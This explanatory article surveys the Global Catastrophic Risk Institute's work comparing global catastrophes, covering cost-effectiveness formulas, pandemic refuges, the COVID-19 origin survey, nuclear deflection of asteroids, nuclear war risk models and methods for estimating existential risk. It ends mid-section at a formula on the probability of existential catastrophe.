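# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's research across risks and what it carried over to AI

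## What is GCRI, and why does it study different catastrophes together?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan US think tank that studies events that could seriously harm or destroy human civilisation. Seth Baum, a geographer, and Tony Barrett, a risk analyst, founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk. It has always been small. In 2018 it was trying to raise $1.5 million, mostly to pay a leadership team of three for three years, and the largest grants to the institute listed in Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) are $250,000 each. A notice on its old website, *New Website At gcri.org*, described the team at the end of 2024 as the smallest ever. Barrett had left his post as research director for a US government job and become a senior adviser; Baum still runs the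 institute. Its recent output includes articles on democracy and catastrophic risk, commentary on AI, a symposium on world peace and a report on militaries, all described on Baum's own site (Baum, 2026).

Most specialists in nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, climate change or AI work on only one of these subjects, but GCRI set out to compare them. The institute explained in *GCRI 2019 Plans* that it starts with no sweeping assumptions about how best to reduce risk, so it looks for opportunities across many risks, though in practice it could work on only some. Because money and attention are limited, funders need some way to compare the value of spending on asteroids with that of spending on arms control. Measures against one catastrophe can also make another more or less likely, which a specialist in either subject could easily miss.

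### Two imperfect terms

A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event severe enough to do major harm to human civilisation worldwide. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, and it would also be existential if the survivors never rebuilt.

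Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, criticized both "existential" and "global" as terms for these risks. "Existential" suggests that something ceases to exist, yet Bostrom's definition also includes humanity surviving indefinitely in a reduced condition. Some scholars therefore use the word only for extinction, which Baum and Barrett thought was sounder English but too narrow because it excludes permanent collapse. "Global" refers to space, though the duration of the damage matters at least as much. It also doesn't specify how severe the harm must be. A terrorist attack that killed one tourist from each continent would literally be global. One author had set the threshold at the death of a quarter of humanity, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had placed it somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, but Baum and Barrett considered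 such figures arbitrary.

They found a definition that Baum had written with Itsuki Handoh in 2014 more meaningful: an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. They suggested that "permanent catastrophe" would be the most precise label for any event that permanently lowers total human welfare. They did not press for the term because they thought arguing over terminology wasted a research field's time.

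Their interest in permanence comes from the ethical assumption that a unit of welfare counts equally whenever and wherever it occurs. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so nearly all of the welfare at stake lies in the future. On that view, a catastrophe matters chiefly for whether civilisation then goes extinct, survives without recovering, or returns to something like its present state. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the step from killing 99% of people to killing everyone is far worse than the step from killing nobody to killing 99%. Baum and Barrett replied that Parfit had assumed the surviving 1% would recover, and that if they did not, killing 99% would be a loss comparable to killing everyone.

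The reply adds to the list of events worth studying, since a war or an epidemic that spares most people could still cause a lasting loss. But the evidence for it is thin, and Baum and Barrett themselves called the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the subject. Readers who discount the distant future, or who do not judge actions by total welfare, also have less reason to accept the argument.

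### Integrated assessment

An integrated assessment combines several lines of research to answer a practical question. Baum and Barrett presented theirs at a colloquium in Los Angeles in March 2017. They started from four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, which actions can reduce them, and by how much. They sorted the risks into four categories by cause.

| Category | Source of the harm | Examples | Actions that reduce the risk |
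|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Side effects of very many small actions in industry, farming and other sectors | Climate change, biodiversity loss | Clean energy, clean agriculture |
| Technology disasters | Misapplication of a powerful technology, where a few actions can have global effects | AI, biotechnology, geoengineering | Safe designs, technology governance |
| Large-scale violence | Intentional harm | Nuclear war, biological war, bioterrorism | Arms control, better international relations |
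| Natural disasters | Processes other than human action | Pandemics, asteroid collisions, solar storms | Disaster prevention, resilience |

The grouping is useful because one action often reduces several risks in the same group. For instance, a shift away from animal-based diets eases climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater depletion. Other measures address only one risk; deflecting an asteroid, for example, does not protect against solar storms.

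A large risk is not always the best place to spend money, because the available actions may barely reduce it or may cost too much. Baum and Barrett therefore ranked actions by the fall in the probability of global catastrophe divided by the cost, adapting a formula that Barrett had proposed:

E(a) = X × (P₀ − Pₐ) / Cₐ

Here E(a) is the expected cost-effectiveness of action *a*, P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, Pₐ is the probability with it, Cₐ is its cost and X is the severity of a global catastrophe. In a comparison of two actions, X appears on both sides and cancels, so nobody has to put a number on how bad the end of civilisation would be.

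Choosing among actions with a fixed budget is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, in which each item has a size and a value, and the goal is to find the most valuable set that fits in the bag. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the probability of a global catastrophe this century is 10%, and that a foundation has $10 million to spend on any of three actions.

| Action (invented figures) | Cost | Fall in probability | Fall per $1 million |
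|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | $6 million | 0.36 points | 0.060 points |
| Hotline between nuclear powers | $5 million | 0.28 points | 0.056 points |
| Geoengineering research | $5 million | 0.27 points | 0.054 points |

Disease surveillance reduces the probability of catastrophe most per dollar, so a funder who started at the top of the ranking would fund it first. That would leave $4 million, too little for either of the other actions, and the probability would be 9.64%. The hotline and the geoengineering research together cost exactly $10 million and would lower the probability to 9.45% if their effects add, so the best set of actions excludes the one with the largest reduction per dollar.

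Baum and Barrett attached two caveats to the formula. First, because it uses a single X, it treats a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity the same as one that kills everyone, although they had just argued that such differences can matter a great deal. Second, if a surviving humanity might go on to produce infinite value, then X is infinite, and it may not cancel because infinity divided by infinity does not straightforwardly equal one. They left both problems for later work. The first is the bigger problem in practice, since any real budget would have to cover catastrophes of very different sizes.

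The cost of an action also depends on the people who would have to carry it out. Baum and Barrett wanted researchers to talk with these officials, companies and citizens, and then include what they learned in the calculation. An action that no government can take is excluded. One that governments could take but dislike costs more, because somebody must spend money or time persuading them. Where direct persuasion fails, Baum and Barrett recommended tying the risk to an issue that already has people's attention, or stressing unrelated benefits. For example, a person who cycles to work for the exercise also saves energy.

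### How one risk changes another

So far the example has assumed that each action affects only one risk. Suppose instead that the geoengineering research lowers the risk from climate change by 0.27 points but raises the risk of some other catastrophe by 0.20. Its net reduction is then 0.07 points. The hotline and the research together now reduce risk by 0.35 points, so disease surveillance alone, at 0.36, becomes the better choice. Analysts call it a risk-risk tradeoff when an action lowers one risk and raises another.

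One catastrophe could plausibly lead to another. In 2013, Baum and two colleagues published a study of a "double catastrophe" involving stratospheric geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The particles need constant renewal. If a nuclear war or a pandemic stopped the work, the suppressed warming would return quickly, and the survivors would have to cope with that too.

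Baum and Barrett saw artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is much more intelligent than humans across a wide range of tasks, as an important case. An ASI with unsafe goals could cause a global catastrophe, while a safe one might help prevent others. To decide well whether to launch an ASI, people would therefore need to study other risks as well as AI and estimate how dangerous the world would be without it, because the reason to launch is stronger when those other risks are worse.

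Some actions lower several risks at once. Baum and Barrett's main example is increasing resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. Spare capacity in supply chains would help after a war, an epidemic or a solar storm, and food stocks would help if smoke, volcanic ash or dust from an asteroid blocked the sunlight. Resilience fails only where the initial disaster kills everybody, as an ASI might. Actions that lower several risks are also easier to analyze. If a measure reduces two risks, it matters less which is larger, but if it reduces one and increases the other, whether it helps overall can depend on the estimates.

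### Pandemic refuges

A refuge keeps part of the population safe during a disaster elsewhere. *A pandemic refuge can exist in an unlikely place* defines a pandemic refuge as a place with low medical risk where the pathogen has not spread significantly. Earlier researchers had looked mainly at island nations such as Iceland and New Zealand. Baum and Vanessa Adams, a geographer at the University of Tasmania, studied China and Western Australia, which are not island nations, over the first two years of COVID-19. They counted a jurisdiction as a refuge if it had isolated itself from the rest of the world and kept the spread of the virus low, and both qualified. In *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), the Society for Risk Analysis concluded from this that a refuge may not need a remote or exotic location.

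SciTechDaily's *How Will Humans Survive an Apocalypse?* estimates that China had 1,358 cases per 100,000 people between March 2020 and January 2022, while the United States had 98,556, more than seventy times as many. These are estimates, not counts of positive tests, and the American figure amounts to nearly one infection per resident. Western Australia relied on its border, which it closed to the rest of the country on 6 April 2020 and kept closed in some form for 697 days, according to *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19*. For most of that time, the state had no community transmission and people inside lived fairly normally. By the end of July 2020, it had recorded 665 cases and nine deaths, according to *Coronavirus Changed the Rules on Everything*, a study of families with infants.

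China had no such head start because the virus was already inside the country. In a passage quoted in The Star's *Coronavirus* (2022), Baum and Adams concluded that a refuge can succeed despite heavy exposure if the jurisdiction is willing to accept the burden of extensive restrictions, and that refuges should learn to suppress outbreaks as well as avoid them.

That burden limits how far others can copy the example. Chik, in *Coronavirus*, reported an Australian researcher's warning that a refuge is hard to maintain and hard to wind down, and that planners must account for the harm to health and well-being. Western Australia recorded its first Omicron case in December 2021, and a full outbreak followed in 2022. Because Baum and Adams chose two successes and no similar places where isolation failed, it is difficult to know whether geography, wealth or political control contributed most. A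 pathogen much deadlier than the COVID-19 virus might make people comply more strictly, or it might keep home the workers who supply a closed territory with food and power.

A refuge is appealing across GCRI's categories, though, because a closed border works against a virus whether it came from a wild animal, escaped from a laboratory or was released on purpose, and the authorities don't need to know which. But the measures needed to prevent the first infection depend on the source.

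### The disputed origin of COVID-19

Baum and Barrett placed pandemics among the natural disasters. If COVID-19 began with a research accident, it belongs with the technology disasters instead, and laboratory safety becomes a higher priority. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on whether a natural origin or a research accident was more likely. Baum co-wrote the paper, and the analysis company Nemesys Insights conducted the survey under GCRI's auspices. The team invited 1,138 people and received usable answers from 168 of them (15%) in 47 countries: 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists and 16 specialists in biosafety, biosecurity or evolutionary genetics. All answered anonymously. To limit official pressure on participants, the team excluded countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not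 free", including China and Russia.

On average, the experts gave a 77% probability to natural zoonosis, the passage of a virus from animals to people, and 21% to a research-related accident. The median answer for a natural origin was 90%, and 42 respondents put it at 96% or higher, but one in five gave some other origin at least a 50% chance. Answers did not differ significantly between epidemiologists and virologists, or between experts from richer and poorer countries. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than fifty "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, arrived at 74% for a natural origin after long online discussions. The similar results are reassuring about the survey's average, but both groups drew on much the same public evidence, so their agreement adds little evidence about where the virus came from.

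Some of the invited experts could recommend others, a method known as snowball sampling, and Medical Brief reported the objection that they might have recommended scientists who thought as they did. Baum also addressed the respondents' familiarity with earlier research, saying the team had found no significant correlation between it and their views on the origin. The low response rate is at least as serious a weakness as the sampling method, because nobody knows what the other 85% would have said. Excluding China, however sensible as a protection, also left out the scientists closest to the first cases.

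For prevention, the more useful part of the survey by Ackerman and colleagues may be its questions about whether proof of either origin would change the experts' views on how to govern future pandemics. Proof of a natural origin would change the views of 43% to 46%, depending on the type of measure, and proof of an accident would change the views of 54% to 74%. Those who imagined a natural origin proposed controls on wildlife markets and on contact with wild animals, while those who imagined an accident proposed stricter laboratory rules. Nine in ten expected the next pandemic to be natural in any case. A funder using Baum and Barrett's formula would not have to wait for the dispute to end, because even with about a one-in-five probability of an accident, a cheap improvement in laboratory safety could be a better purchase than an expensive programme on wildlife.

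### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

Asteroid collision is perhaps the best understood global catastrophic risk. Baum and Barrett pointed to the simple physics, the record of past impacts and the telescope surveys, which had found nothing on course for an imminent collision. The analysis they considered the most detailed defined a cataclysm as a collision releasing 200 megatons or more, and found that an asteroid only 300 metres across could release that much energy. But nobody knows what such a collision would do to civilisation.

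A nuclear explosion could push a threatening asteroid off course. At first, Baum was fairly receptive to the idea. In his 2015 magazine column *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, he wrote that a stockpile reserved for asteroids merited serious consideration and did not seem, at first glance, likely to interfere with arms control and disarmament.

In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) questions whether using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids would reduce overall risk. Space agencies have other ways to deflect an asteroid, so nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest objects and those discovered very late. Such collisions would be extremely severe but also extremely rare, so the nuclear option would reduce only the small risk that remains after other methods are used. That benefit must be weighed against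 the possibility that a deflection programme would make nuclear war or other violent conflict more likely.

As a hypothetical example, if a nuclear programme prevented one catastrophic collision every million years on average, it would lower the annual probability of catastrophe by one in a million. If it also raised the annual probability of an equally severe war by one in a million, that would cancel the benefit. No analyst can detect a change that small, and Baum could not establish even whether the programme would make war more or less likely.

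His follow-up, *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions* (2021), leaned towards caution because nuclear deflection might raise the total risk to humanity, though the effect was difficult to assess. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2019 study attributes the difficulty to the conflict side of the comparison, where the outcome depends on complicated social and geopolitical reactions. Astronomers can count asteroids, but the comparison could go no further without a usable estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

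## How does GCRI analyse the risk of nuclear war?

Analysts can estimate the risk of common events by counting past cases. Road crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year in a world of 7.6 billion, so the average person's annual risk of dying in one is about one in 6,000. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) considered the same calculation for nuclear war, which they defined as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. One such war, the Second World War, had occurred in 72 years of nuclear weapons, which suggests a rate of one in 72 a year.

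They gave four reasons for rejecting that figure. First, the Second World War began before nuclear weapons existed and ended while only one country had them, so that country had no nuclear retaliation to fear, and those conditions will not return. Second, the danger in any given year depends on that year's politics, which an average over many years doesn't show. These two reasons don't indicate whether the true rate is higher or lower, but the other two suggest it is higher. Third, several crises and false alarms might have ended in nuclear war. Fourth, if a large enough war had happened, there might be nobody left to count it, so survivors will tend to see a reassuring history however dangerous it was.

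GCRI's alternative is to break the path to war into steps, because some of the early steps have happened often enough to count.

### Rates and probabilities

An *annualized rate*, written λ, is the average number of events of a given type expected per year. It differs from the probability that at least one such event happens in a given period, which can never exceed 100%. If the rate stays constant, the probability of at least one event in *t* years is:

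P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

A rate of 0.1 a year gives a 9.5% probability of nuclear war within one year, 63% within a decade and more than 99.99% within a century. A rate of one in 72 a year gives 75% within a century, and even one in 1,000 gives nearly 10%. A low rate almost equals the probability for a single year, so people often use the two terms interchangeably. The calculations assume a constant rate, but real rates change as tension between nuclear powers rises and falls.

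### A crisis that escalates

In 2008, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman applied the step-by-step approach to one scenario, a full-scale war between Russia and the United States that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He multiplied the annual rate of events that could set off such a crisis by the probability that such an event becomes a crisis, the probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis, and the probability that this first use leads to full-scale war.

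Hellman used the historical record to estimate that initiating events occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that each has a 0.33 probability of becoming a crisis. No crisis of this kind has led to nuclear use, so he let each of the last two probabilities vary between 0.1 and 0.5.

- Low end: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002 a year
- High end: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 a year

At constant rates, that is a probability of about 2% to 39% per century. Baum and colleagues noted that Hellman cited only three possible initiating events: the Cuban crisis itself, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. The true uncertainty is wider than the range above because, with slightly different luck, there could have been no such events or six.

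Even without good numbers, the formula shows four places where governments could reduce the risk. Bunn's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) describes a similar path from peace through crisis and conflict to nuclear use. He considers preventing crises the key step, because any military crisis between nuclear-armed states is dangerous.

### A false alarm that nobody catches

Hellman's scenario requires somebody to decide to use nuclear weapons first. In an *inadvertent nuclear war*, a state mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is retaliation. Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled this kind of war between the United States and Russia in 2013. They followed an alarm up the American chain of command, on the understanding that Russia has a similar process:

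1. A warning system reports a possible attack, which automatically triggers a Missile Display Conference.
2. If the officers cannot dismiss the alarm, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If it still looks real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which includes a briefing to the president and the secretary of defense.
4. The conference ends with a decision to launch or not to launch.

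The rate of inadvertent war is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the probabilities of passing from each step to the next. One false alarm occurred in November 1979, when a technician loaded a training tape into an operational computer, which then showed a major Soviet attack. Bomber crews prepared to take off, but the Threat Assessment Conference ended after six minutes because radar and satellites showed no attack.

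Barrett, Baum and Hostetler combined four versions of the sequence in a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events and conditions that would produce a disaster. The alarm could come from a usual cause, such as an equipment fault, or from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like the work of the other country, and either could happen during a crisis or in a calm period. Officers are probably more likely to believe an alarm in a crisis, and a terrorist attack would be harder to dismiss because a real bomb would have exploded.

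For the usual alarms, they relied on a 1985 master's thesis by B. Y. D. Marsh, who had compiled American false alarms from 1977 to 1983, about one a year. They assumed that alarms still occurred at that rate, and they used probability distributions for the quantities they were unsure of. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, gave the results as 5% to 95% ranges, meaning there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The range was 0.0002 to 0.07 a year under one set of assumptions, or 2% to 99.9% per century, and 0.00001 to 0.05 a year under another, or 0.1% to 99% per century.

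The top of the first range looks too high, because at a constant 0.07 a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without an inadvertent war would be only 3%. But the warning about survivors looking back applies here too, and fifty years without such a war is too short a record to tell an annual rate of 0.00001 from one of 0.001.

Marsh himself had calculated much lower figures for a policy of launching only if radar and satellites both report an attack. A land-based Soviet missile took about 27 minutes to arrive, so two independent false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other. With one alarm a year, the probability is 0.000051 a year, or once in about 20,000 years. This estimate depends heavily on the alarms being independent. In November 1961, the failure of a single telephone switch cut off the US Strategic Air Command from its warning radar in Greenland and the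 air defence headquarters in Colorado at the same moment. Commanders feared an attack and ordered crews to prepare for takeoff.

### Fourteen ways for a war to start

Hellman's crisis and the false alarm are both partial accounts of the risk, and both concern only two countries. The 2018 model by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett was an attempt to include every important route to nuclear war between any states. Its main equation has two terms:

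λNW = λT × PT + λF × PF

Here λNW is the total annualized rate of nuclear war. The first term covers intentional first strikes, where λT is the rate of threatening events, such as wars and crises, and PT is the probability that one of them provokes a nuclear attack. The second term covers mistaken retaliation, where λF is the rate at which a state wrongly comes to believe it is under nuclear attack, and PF is the probability that it then launches.

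The two branches divide into 14 scenarios. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and assigned each to a scenario.

| Branch | Route to war | Scenarios | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional first strike | Deliberate escalation of a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis | 3 | 29 | Berlin crisis, 1961 |
| Intentional first strike | Unintended escalation of the same three | 3 | 5 | B-59 submarine, 1962 |
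| Mistaken retaliation | A nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: unauthorised, terrorist or accidental | 4 | 11 | Two bombs fall on North Carolina, 1961 |
| Mistaken retaliation | False alarm from an exercise, another event, human error or a technical fault | 4 | 15 | Norwegian research rocket, 1995 |

Eleven of the 14 scenarios involve some kind of mistake, but the other three account for almost half the incidents. Neither count measures probability. Baum and colleagues searched more thoroughly for wars than for terrorist plots, and they found more about the United States because it is relatively open. Some of their classifications are debatable. For instance, they listed a 1968 bomber crash in Greenland as an accident on home soil, though the bomber was American and Greenland is Danish.

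The equation is most useful for policies that raise one of its two terms and lower the other, such as keeping missiles on high alert. A state with missiles on high alert can fire them within minutes, before an enemy destroys them. That should strengthen deterrence, the use of threatened retaliation to discourage attack, and so lower λT and PT. But high alert also makes it easier to launch by mistake, which raises PF, and it may make leaders more likely to believe an alarm, which raises λF.

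As an invented example, suppose that on high alert the first term is 0.0010 and the second is 0.0005, for a total of 0.0015 a year. If lower alert cut the second term to 0.0001, it would reduce the total risk unless weaker deterrence added more than 0.0004 to the first, or one extra war every 2,500 years on average. A government can use the equation to identify what it needs to estimate, but no historical record could be used to measure so small a change.

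Baum, de Neufville and Barrett gave no total probability of nuclear war. They thought any figure would require considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. They would have needed a rate and a conditional probability for every scenario, and estimating the later steps would have meant judging how close each incident had come to war. GCRI describes its nuclear war models as the most sophisticated available, which may be true of their structure.

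### How close was a near miss?

Around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and could not tell whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. By some accounts he wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The submarine's communications officer later said Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but that they never came close to launching the torpedo on purpose. Sources conflict on whether the crew could have fired without orders from Moscow.

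Specialists disagree in the same way about the whole record of incidents. Patricia Lewis and colleagues, in a 2014 report for the think tank Chatham House, judged that many had come quite close to nuclear war. Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since 1945 had come close. Lewis's side can point to how few people or safeguards stood in the way of war, while Tertrais's side can point to their success every time.

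During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy thought the chance of the Soviets going to war was between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at up to one in 100 when he looked back 26 years later. Scouras (2019) observed in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that either estimate could be defended, depending on how one interprets B-59 and the other close calls. Hellman's range of 0.1 to 0.5 for the probability of nuclear use in a crisis includes Kennedy's estimate but not Bundy's. Using Bundy's one in 100 would reduce the low end of Hellman's result tenfold, to 0.00002 a year.

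### From blocked sunlight to hunger and disease

Risk depends on severity as well as probability. In a companion model, also from 2018, Baum and Barrett traced the effects of nuclear explosions along five branches: thermal radiation, blast, ionizing radiation, electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment) and human perceptions. The last covers political and cultural reactions, such as the change in attitudes to warfare after Hiroshima. Many effects appear in more than one branch, so Baum and Barrett built 15 reusable modules.

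Nuclear explosions can lead to famine because their thermal radiation sets cities on fire, and the smoke rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight. The surface becomes colder, darker and drier, so harvests fail. People use up food stocks and may try to produce alternative foods, but those who still go hungry become malnourished and more vulnerable to infection. They are also less able to work, which damages the services that would otherwise contain an epidemic. Baum thought disease might be one of the largest effects of a nuclear war, and compared it with the 1918 influenza, which killed many more people than the First World War.

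The same smoke would reduce solar power and could push survivors towards fossil fuels, while the collapse of farming would cut greenhouse gas emissions. These effects are another example of the links between catastrophes that GCRI set out to study. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* also describes how even a limited nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices and cause water and power failures far from any explosion.

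Baum and Barrett did not put numbers on their modules, and scientists still dispute how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. *Nuclear winter* is the global cooling and crop failure that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours compared studies of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 explosions of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues found cooling of about 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who expected less smoke to reach the stratosphere, found 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. 80,000 Hours guessed that the truth lay between the two, and noted that both groups may have had reasons to favour their own conclusions, because Robock and Toon think the fear of nuclear winter keeps the world safe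 and the US government funded the Los Alamos work.

In a widely quoted 2013 estimate, Ira Helfand calculated that two billion people would be at risk of starvation after such a war. Baum thought the reasoning was sound but doubted the number, because Helfand had used single values for very uncertain quantities. Helfand also did not count deaths from disease and further violence, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

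Whether nuclear war could end humanity is a separate question. Scouras thought that in every credible scenario, people would survive to repopulate the Earth. Baum was less ready to rule out extinction. He pointed out that the climate scientists who expected survivors in Australia and New Zealand had studied the environment rather than the people.

### Who uses the numbers?

In *Reflections*, Baum concluded that analysts should now concentrate on reaching decision-makers rather than on more research, because the main bottleneck was how little decision-makers used risk analysis. In the debate over disarmament, one side stresses how destructive nuclear war would be, and the other stresses that deterrence makes major war less frequent. Both can be right, in which case the answer depends on which effect is larger, and neither side had seriously tried to measure that.

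Baum's experience suggests how hard that would be. In 2015 he compared the two effects and concluded in favour of rapid disarmament, largely because of nuclear winter. Three years later he was no longer convinced by his analysis because it had not properly considered the long-term future of civilisation.

Scouras put more weight on uncertainty. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 respondents estimated the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Only 18 gave an answer in the most common range, 1% to 9%. Scouras wrote that often nobody knows whether a proposed measure, such as smaller arsenals, would do good or harm overall. He wanted new studies that combine several disciplines, and humility about intuitive estimates. His order of work seems better for the alert problem, because an official can do little with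 a range of 0.00001 to 0.05.

Leaders pay attention to probabilities in a crisis, even if they come from intelligence agencies instead of fault trees. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report of an American assessment from autumn 2022. The assessment gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Bunn gives the condition as a Ukrainian counteroffensive that threatened Crimea. Either way, the probability was conditional, so if the chance of an encirclement had been one in five, that route would have added 10 percentage points to the total risk. Such forecasts are also hard to check, because good calibration would require many cases of nuclear use and near misses.

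After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Baum wrote that the invasion had especially strong implications for the risk of nuclear war. In February 2026, Baum judged that the risk of nuclear escalation over Ukraine might seem low, but saw warning signs that this could change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired that month without a replacement, as Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) noted.

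Forecasters have given the overall figures that GCRI withheld. 80,000 Hours collected the annual estimates below, and the last column shows the result of applying the constant-rate formula to each. The Existential Persuasion Tournament was a 2022 forecasting contest, and Metaculus is a public forecasting platform.

| Forecast | What counts | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.54% | 42% |
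| Persuasion Tournament, nuclear experts (2022) | The same | 0.61% | 46% |
| Metaculus (2024) | A nuclear detonation as an act of war | 0.92% | 60% |
| Metaculus (2024) | A nuclear exchange | 0.28% | 24% |
| Good Judgment (2018) | A state's nuclear detonation kills at least one person | 0.40% | 33% |

These forecasts cover different events. A terrorist bomb that killed 2,000 people would count in the tournament, but it would not count as a nuclear war under GCRI's definition unless it led one state to attack another. A single weapon used on a battlefield could count as an act of war without starting an exchange. Metaculus's figure for an exchange is less than a third of its figure for a detonation. Hellman's estimate of 0.02% to 0.5% a year covers only one way that full-scale war between two countries could start, so its overlap with the forecasts does not confirm them.

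The gap is far larger for the end of civilisation. 80,000 Hours put the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20% to 50%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at around 0.01%.

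## Can the probability of an existential catastrophe be estimated, including one caused by AI?

80,000 Hours' two figures imply that between one in 2,000 and one in 5,000 nuclear wars would end in existential catastrophe. Nobody can check that fraction against experience, but researchers have published many estimates of the same kind. Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 of them, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and compared their methods in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020). They used "existential" loosely, to include the collapse of civilisation and other major catastrophes as well as extinction.

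### Ten methods in four groups

Some estimates use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The doomsday argument, for example, treats people alive today as if they were at a random point in human history. This gives a 97.5% probability that at least 2.5% of that history is still to come. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, the chance of extinction within the next 5,100 years is therefore below 2.5%. Another version of the argument gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century.

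A second group of methods relies on models. The simplest models count past events or multiply the probabilities of successive steps, as Hellman did for nuclear war. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads. Ron Fouchier, who had carried out such experiments, used the same model and got an answer that differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million. Fault trees can represent more complicated combinations of events. Bayesian networks assign each event a probability for every combination of its causes, so they can also represent events that make one another more likely. Researchers can also adapt a large existing model, such as a climate model, to study extreme outcomes.

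The third group is opinion, from one person or from a survey. Combining survey answers can produce odd results. For example, three experts might estimate the probability that somebody builds superintelligence and the probability that it then causes extinction. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. Multiplying the two median answers gives 25%, but multiplying each expert's own answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

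Methods in the fourth group also use opinion, but with more structure. Analysts can give more weight to people with good track records, question experts more carefully, or set up a prediction market. David Manheim carefully questioned infectious disease specialists, several of whom denied that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them imagine what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still thought it impossible, and that expert could now explain why, citing confidence in the public health response.

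Beard and colleagues rated each method informally on four criteria.

| Group | Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract argument | Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Models | Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Models | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Models | Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
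| Models | Adapted large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Opinion | One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion | Surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured opinion | Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured opinion | Careful questioning and discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured opinion | Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

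The reviewers found no method that was best overall. They were more critical of researchers for repeatedly using poor estimates when better ones existed. They cited Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war as a good example, and noted that Hellman had openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on AI.

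### How bad is bad enough?

Baum replied the same year. The most severe catastrophes have never happened, as GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, so past events cannot supply their probability. Baum divided the problem in two:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

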